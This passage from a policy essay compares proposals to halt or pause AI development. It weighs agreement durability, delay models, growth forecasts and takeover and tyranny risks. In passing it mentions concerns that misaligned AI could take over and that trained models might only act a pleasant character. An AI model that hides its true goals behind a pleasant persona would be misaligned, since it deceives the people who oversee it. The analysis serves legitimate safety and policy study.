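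If a country inside or outside the agreement tried to build superintelligence, the members would start with diplomacy and economic sanctions, and could then disrupt the project by other means. The agreement might still fail. Scher and colleagues accept that leaders could have to choose between the risk that a secret project succeeds and the risk of ending the halt and building superintelligence themselves.

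### Making people smarter during the halt

Yudkowsky and Soares hope governments would use part of the pause to enhance human intelligence. They argue that people "one or two steps beyond" Einstein might notice their own biases and stop believing in clever ideas that don't work. People also share basic motives, so a somewhat smarter person would be much easier to trust than an AI system. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, another page on the book's website, adds that such people might design better treaties and institutions, and that faster progress in science and medicine would leave less reason to rush towards superhuman AI.

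*HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) supports enhancement with the reversal test, which comes from Bostrom's earlier work. The argument is that making people less intelligent would probably not reduce the risk of extinction, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present level of intelligence were already the best, so raising it would probably reduce the risk. This is incomplete, because the effect depends on what smarter people do. They might solve alignment during a halt, but they might also build superintelligence sooner if the race continued.

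The main technical options for raising human intelligence are selecting embryos, editing genes in embryos or adults, and connecting brains to computers. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement thought that reproductive genetics could very likely raise intelligence by two standard deviations, and fairly likely by three to six. If a group of children averaged three standard deviations above today's mean, with the usual spread, about 16% of them would be more than four standard deviations above it, compared with about one person in 32,000 now. Ten thousand such children would include about as many people at that level as an ordinary population of 50 million. However, high test scores would not guarantee the self-knowledge that Yudkowsky and Soares hope for.

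This approach is slow. If the technology took 15 years to develop and the children needed 25 years to grow up and learn the field, they would start their research after 40 years. An agreement would have only about a 16% chance of lasting that long if it had the same 4.5% yearly chance of ending as the arms control agreements in the earlier table. Enhancing adults would be much quicker, but someone who had proposed doing this with gene editing later called the proposal far too optimistic without major breakthroughs.

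Yudkowsky and Soares are very uncertain whether enhancing human intelligence would work. They recommend it as one of several approaches, and want slow, careful progress because a group of enhanced people might try to seize power. They say enhancement can't compete with AI development already under way, so the halt has to come first. In the discussion of *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence*, a supporter of gene editing still thought alignment would most likely be solved by smart people working on it now, but wanted a plan ready in case governments agreed to a pause.

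### If an agreement breaks after three years

Lifland thinks Plan S is much better than Plans B, C and D but worse than Plan A, mainly because the agreement might not last. If either plan broke down after three years, people would have gained the same amount of time. But under Plan A, improved AI systems would already have done a lot of alignment research and helped people make better decisions, which is much more useful work than AI would have done under Plan S.

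The model used throughout can show when this argument holds. Suppose alignment needs a median of five years of work. For three years, researchers work 1.5 times as fast as they would without AI under Plan S, and three times as fast under Plan A because their models keep improving. When the agreement breaks, a race begins, which lasts a year under Plan S. Under Plan A it also lasts a year if the two countries destroy their extra chips, but only two weeks if they don't, because Forethought expects an intelligence explosion to be 25 times as fast by then. Under either plan, stronger models triple the speed of research during the race.

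The table shows the probability that researchers finish in time. The second row assumes that stronger models help no more than today's, so research goes 1.5 times as fast throughout.

| How much stronger models help | Plan S | Plan A, extra chips destroyed | Plan A, extra chips remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research goes three times as fast | 66% | 81% | 73% |
| No more than today's models | 57% | 57% | 46% |

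These figures leave out the danger of building stronger models under Plan A. In the first row, Plan A would lose its advantage if building them caused a catastrophe more than about 19% of the time with the extra chips destroyed, or 9% with the chips still there. Lifland is therefore right about a deal that breaks after three years, provided stronger models help a lot and the safeguards hold. In the second row, Plan A is never better, and it is clearly worse if the chips remain.

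Lifland accepts that Plan S has a simpler start, which leaves fewer opportunities for a disastrous mistake. Under Plan A, regulators are more likely to let companies advance too quickly. If an agreement were very unlikely to fail, he would consider the plans close in value and Plan S possibly better. He would still want Plan S to lead to superintelligence within 30 to 100 years, because of secret projects and dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war.

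Commenters replied that Lifland underrated the advantages of simplicity. One summarised Plan S as a rule not to train new AI until there was very strong consensus that doing so was a good idea. Plan A requires regulators to keep telling good safety cases from bad ones while companies continue development, and the commenter thought nobody yet knew how to write rules for that. Governments have also held back cloning, and to some extent nuclear power, for long periods. These precedents are encouraging but imperfect, since neither technology seemed likely to make one country overwhelmingly powerful.

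The same commenter wanted several years of delay to break the AI companies' momentum, until people everywhere treated training a new model as dangerous. Returning to careful scaling later might then be safer. A critic in the discussion of *What's the plan for Plan A legislation* argued that recent political momentum pointed towards a halt anyway, and that Plan A had more ways to fail. The reply was that no agreement could stop all AI progress for millennia, so people would eventually face the same choice again. That is a good argument against a permanent halt, but a twenty-year halt could still be useful.

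### Where the two sides divide

The two sides disagree about how hard alignment is, but which plan is better also depends on how long an agreement would last. Suppose alignment would take a median of fifty years of research. If Plan S lasted thirty years and today's models made research 1.5 times as fast, researchers would have a 46% chance of finishing. But only about a quarter of agreements would last that long, whether one uses the historical rate or extends Plan A's forecasts. If shorter agreements achieve nothing, the overall chance of success is about 11%.

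Suppose Plan A lasted its full ten years, which its authors think has a 52% chance of happening. If stronger models made research three times as fast for five years and five times as fast for the next five, the overall chance of success would be about 21%, before subtracting the risk of building those models. If they helped no more than today's models, it would be about 6%. So even someone who thinks alignment is extremely hard might prefer Plan A if they expect a lot of help from AI. To match Plan A's 21%, Plan S would need almost an even chance of lasting thirty years, or about a 2.5% risk of failure each year.

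| Question | Answer that favours a pause near human level | Answer that favours an early halt |
|---|---|---|
| How much can stronger AI help with alignment? | It can do years of research in months | It lacks the abilities that matter most |
| Can people contain AI at that level? | Yes, with careful safeguards | Probably not every time |
| How long can an agreement last? | Perhaps a decade | Several decades, if the rule is simple |
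| Can regulators judge each new model? | Well enough to keep going slowly | No, so they need a clear line |

The two sides also differ in their values. Some critics consider it abhorrent for people to hand power to AI within about a decade, even if everyone survives. One critic expected Plan A to almost certainly leave humanity with only a tiny fraction of what the future could offer, and preferred Plan S because it gives people more chances to prevent this. Someone with this view might favour a long halt even if alignment turned out to be easy.

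Experiments could narrow some of these disagreements. Researchers can test whether stronger models speed up difficult alignment work, and they can try to break the proposed safeguards before anyone relies on them. It is much harder to test in advance how long governments would keep a halt in place.

The plans may also differ less in practice by the time governments can choose between them. One supporter of a halt thought that even a very successful political campaign might need three years to bring one about, and that by then developers would have reached the limit of what was safe. If developers already had top-expert-level AI when governments signed an agreement, an early halt would no longer be possible. Governments would have to pause at that level or go back to weaker models, and the remaining dispute would be about how long to wait.

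## What delay costs and when it stops being worth it

Governments that pause AI development have to decide how long to wait. Each extra year gives alignment researchers more time, but it also postpones the good that advanced AI could do and leaves people exposed to other dangers.

### Cures that come later

About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom treats these deaths as a major harm of delay. He compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery on a patient who will die without it. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If an aligned superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. If the only choice were between building it now and never building it, building it would raise life expectancy unless the risk of it killing everyone was above about 97%.

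That figure is so high because the choice leaves out the option of waiting. When Bostrom allows a delay,

best wait = (1/r) × ln(p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁))

where p is the risk of catastrophe from launching today, r is the rate at which research lowers it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). If the result is negative, launching at once is best.

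| Risk if launched today | Research cuts the risk by 1% a year | By 10% a year | By 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | 7 months |
| 20% | Launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 9 years | 4 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

If alignment research is very slow, there is usually little reason to delay launching AI. If it is very fast, a short delay is enough to complete the work. Old, sick and poor people have the most reason to want an early launch, because they have less to lose and less time to wait.

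Two assumptions shorten the waits in Bostrom's model. He considers only people already alive, whereas his 2003 work showed that even very long delays can be worthwhile for someone who also values future generations. He also assumes a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, or about 200 million deaths in the first year. The actual number is about 62 million, so the model overstates how many people would die in the first few years of delay.

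In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström treats Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in the present circumstances. But Bostrom also recommends being ready to pause once a system is nearly complete, and he stresses that his analysis omits other important factors.

### How fast the slow path would be

Supporters of Plan A reply that their slow path would still feel extremely fast. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander says that people hoping for double-digit economic growth in the 2030s would get triple-digit growth, and that those hoping for a cure for cancer by 2050 would get one by 2035. According to 80,000 Hours, the economy in the scenario roughly doubles every year, and only 8% of Americans do paid work by the mid-2030s.

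Most economists expect much less growth. In a survey quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026), economists and AI experts forecast growth of only 3.5% a year by 2050, even when they imagined extremely rapid progress in AI by 2030. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) predicts that AI's capabilities will grow explosively, but considers economic growth above 10% extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years. In the most extreme scenario in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and growth reaches 15%.

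| Yearly growth | Where the figure comes from | Size of the economy after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4% | The United States in 2025 | 1.3 times as large |
| 3.5% | The survey, with rapid AI progress | 1.4 times |
| 4–5% | Moll and Imas | 1.5–1.6 times |
| 15% | Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario | 4 times |
| 100% | Plan A | About 1,000 times |

The forecasts differ partly because Plan A assumes that robots will take over physical work as well. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses data on American industry to estimate that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. But *The AI industrial explosion, part 2* finds that even after full automation, the first doubling of energy production would take about four years (growth of about 19% a year), because few of today's factories make the machines that an automated economy would need.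 The second doubling would take about half as long.

Séb Krier, a critic of Plan A, argues that its economic model moves far too quickly from AI that can perform a task to robots that are reliable and legal substitutes for almost all labour. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* replies that he does not engage with the detailed reasons given for expecting fast growth. His objection is still a good one for the early 2030s. Annual doubling seems more plausible several years after robots can do nearly everything, if it happens at all.

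Alexander also compares the authors' forecast for a slow path with other people's forecasts for a fast one. If the authors are right about how powerful AI will be, a race that went well might lead to a cure for cancer several years before 2035, and the people who died of cancer in between would have died because of the slowdown. If Moll and Imas are right, a slowdown that held growth at 2.4% instead of 4.5% for ten years would leave the economy about 18% smaller. Alexander accepts that he is "wrong about everything" if AI will produce only a few modest innovations in the 2040s.

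Medical progress may do more than growth to make a long delay worthwhile. Bostrom calculates that if treatments developed without superintelligence cut the rate of age-related decline by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years would carry less risk of death than waiting ten years does now. Plan A could make such treatments more likely by using human-level AI to develop them, although Bostrom expects clinical trials to slow any cure.

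### Other dangers, and who gains power

Nuclear war and pandemics remain possible during a slowdown. Alexander also lists falling birth rates and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules, which existing immune systems might not recognise) as dangers. He expects the danger from AI to fall as alignment research advances while these other dangers grow, until further delay does more harm than good.

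AI itself might increase some of these risks. Bostrom warns that systems just short of superintelligence could help people make biological weapons or provoke a major war. A pause near human level would leave those systems in use while withholding the stronger ones that might defend against them. An early halt would avoid this problem but leave us with less help from AI against a natural pandemic.

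A slowdown may also give too much power to the people who enforce it. Krier thinks governments have caused more of history's horrors than companies have, and that Plan A would give them the tools for deep repression. Plan A's response is that an American president can already take control of an AI company under emergency powers or block its products with export controls, and that publishing how companies train AI would let the public see what the government sees. This is a reasonable answer to the fear of secret control over AI development, but it does much less to stop a government from openly using its access to data centres against its own citizens.

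Bostrom also notes that exempting national security from a pause could move AI development into the military, where fewer people can scrutinise it. He adds that a strict worldwide ban could become permanent, because nobody would be free to continue development elsewhere.

Countries that stay outside an agreement can gain on those that join. Plan A addresses this by including China, but Forethought's Davidson worries that China would then gain on the United States under the agreement. The United States has ten times as much compute as China before the agreement but less than twice as much by 2040, and China can use all the published algorithms. Davidson thinks that if the agreement collapsed and China won the resulting race, a single dictator would probably rule the world. He still expects Plan A to reduce the danger of an AI takeover by much more than it increases the danger of such a dictatorship.

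### The 2023 argument that a pause would backfire

In an online debate in 2023, one opponent argued that a pause would do harm whether or not every country took part. If only some did, AI development would move to the others, and companies would rush ahead once the limits ended. If every country did, enforcing the pause would probably require a world government. The opponent put the chance of tyranny at 30–40% if such a pause worked, and the existential risk from misaligned AI at 1–2%.

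The opponent also expected alignment research to stagnate. Before GPT-3 in 2020, researchers had nothing resembling a general intelligence to study and relied on theories that, in the opponent's view, had mostly failed. Later progress came from training real models to be helpful and harmless. Without stronger models, researchers might return to speculation they couldn't test with experiments.

One supporter of international limits replied that nobody was proposing a brief pause by a few countries, followed by no limits. The supporter argued that national rules were meant to lead to an international agreement, and that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had mostly worked without a world government. Another critic doubted that training models to be pleasant was progress on alignment, since it might only teach them to play a nicer character.

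By 2026 the argument that alignment research would stagnate during a pause had weakened, at least against a pause of a few years. Researchers now have capable agents to study, and AI systems have helped them reduce known alignment failures. Stagnation remains a serious objection to a halt of several decades, when researchers might run out of useful experiments on existing models. The argument about other countries became stronger against a pause by the United States alone, because Chinese developers are usually within a year of the leading American companies and often let anyone download their models.

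Whether a slowdown is worth the risk of tyranny depends mostly on how dangerous AI is. If misaligned AI carries a 2% risk, a 30–40% chance of tyranny is far too much to accept. Kokotajlo puts the risk from misaligned AI above 50% in a race and at 15% under Plan A, so the plan would cut it by at least 35 percentage points, which is about the same as the estimated chance of tyranny. All these figures are personal guesses. Plan A may also make tyranny less likely because it relies on mutual inspections rather than a world government.

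### The jump when restrictions end

If companies keep buying chips during a pause, capabilities can jump when it ends, and a longer pause makes the jump larger. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year, as in the earlier example, companies could train a model with about 100 times as much compute after a five-year pause, or 9,500 times as much after ten years. The models they skipped might have revealed new kinds of misalignment while people could still correct them. Society would also have had no chance to adapt to those intermediate models.

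Plan A tries to deter cheating by having each country threaten to destroy the other's new data centres. Davidson argues that the comparison with nuclear deterrence gives a reason to doubt this threat. Fear of retaliation keeps the United States from attacking Russia with nuclear weapons. It might likewise keep China from destroying a cheating America's data centres, because the United States would then destroy China's. The cheater might also copy its model weights to a safe place before losing its data centres.

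*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by a co-author of the plan, responds that the two countries could keep reserves of chips in roughly the same proportion as before the agreement. If both then lost their new data centres, they would return to something like the old balance of power. This would be less frightening for both governments, but they would still have to sacrifice much of their economies to get there.

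Governments could avoid much of the jump in AI capabilities at the end of a pause by limiting the supply of chips as well as their use, or by letting models improve gradually. The jump is therefore a strong objection to a badly designed pause but a weaker one to slowdowns in general.

### A rule for how long to wait

Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs the danger of launching superintelligence against the other dangers that build up while people wait. Let F(T) be the chance that researchers have solved alignment after T years, and h the yearly risk of some other catastrophe. People need to survive the wait and solve alignment, so

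P(good outcome) = (1 − h)ᵀ × F(T)

Waiting another year is worthwhile as long as it raises F, the chance of having solved alignment, by a proportion larger than h. On the earlier log-normal curve, with a median of five years and a spread of 1, the tenth year raises F from 72% to 76%, a proportional gain of almost 5%. The proportional gain from the 29th year is only about 0.3%.

| What each year of waiting puts at risk | Yearly risk | Best time to stop waiting |
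|---|---|---|
| Humanity's future, from other catastrophes | 0.3% | About 29 years |
| The same, in a more dangerous world | 1% | About 19 years |
| The lives of people alive today, at Bostrom's death rate | 2.5% | About 13 years |

The first two rates are assumptions, and neither is low. An annual risk of 0.3% means a 26% chance of catastrophe over a century, and 1% means a 63% chance. The rule should count only disasters about as bad as losing control of AI, so a terrible pandemic that humanity recovered from would count for much less.

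Governments do not have to find the exact best length for a delay. With other risks at 0.3%, ending the delay after 20 years instead of the best length of 29 lowers the chance of a good outcome only from 88% to 86%, but ending it after five lowers the chance to 49%. If AI made research five times as fast throughout, the best length would fall from 29 years to about ten.

### When the agreement may not last

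The rule's most important omission is that governments may not be able to wait that long. If agreements to slow AI development ended at the same rate as past arms control agreements, only about a quarter would last 29 years.

This does not automatically mean they should plan for a shorter wait. If an agreement ends peacefully in its eighth year, people are no worse off than if they had always planned to stop then. A shorter plan makes sense if a breakdown would be worse than an orderly end, for example because it led to war or a race with stored-up chips. The expected harm then counts as another cost of each year:

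yearly cost of waiting = h + chance of breakdown × share of the good outcome it destroys

If a breakdown would halve the chance of a good outcome and other risks run at 0.3%, the historical breakdown rate of 4.5% a year reduces the best length for a slowdown from 29 years to between 12 and 13. The rate of roughly 9% implied by Lifland's forecast for the first five years reduces it to about nine. The case for a plan of around ten years therefore depends heavily on how destructive a breakdown would be.

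Setting a fixed launch date also ignores what researchers learn along the way. In one version of Bostrom's model, developers launch early if a system keeps passing safety tests and wait longer if it fails. This works only if officials let the results change their decision. Otherwise, they might keep postponing the launch or go ahead on schedule despite the warnings.

### How long others think people should wait

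Published recommendations differ partly because their authors count different costs. Lifland recommends 30 to 100 years for an agreement that is very unlikely to fail. The low end of that range is close to the rule's answer when other risks run at 0.3%. Alexander thinks the other dangers alone suggest waiting "decades and not centuries", but he recommends only a decade or two because the agreement might collapse. Bostrom recommends pauses of only months or a few years, partly because he counts the deaths of people alive today.

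Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He warns that it would be rational for selfish decision-makers who value their own survival to accept even more risk. Leaders who would personally benefit from superintelligence may therefore want to end the delay too soon.

Davidson does not recommend a particular length for a pause, but he leans towards a freeze on chips, which would make the jump after a longer pause less dangerous. If a failed agreement then did less damage, it would be worth waiting longer under the rule.

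*Five counterintuitive insights* argues that a well-run slowdown of five years could reduce risk far more than a badly run one of ten. Its author gives a 95% chance of a great future if governments carry out Plan A well for ten years, 50% if they simply impose harsh compute limits for as long, and 20% if they do not slow down at all. On these guesses, even a crude slowdown greatly improves the odds, although the author thinks one that came too early or wasted its time could do more harm than good. The 95% assumes that the plan goes well, but it could break down, and the author sees a roughly 20% chance that a covert project would overtake the agreement.
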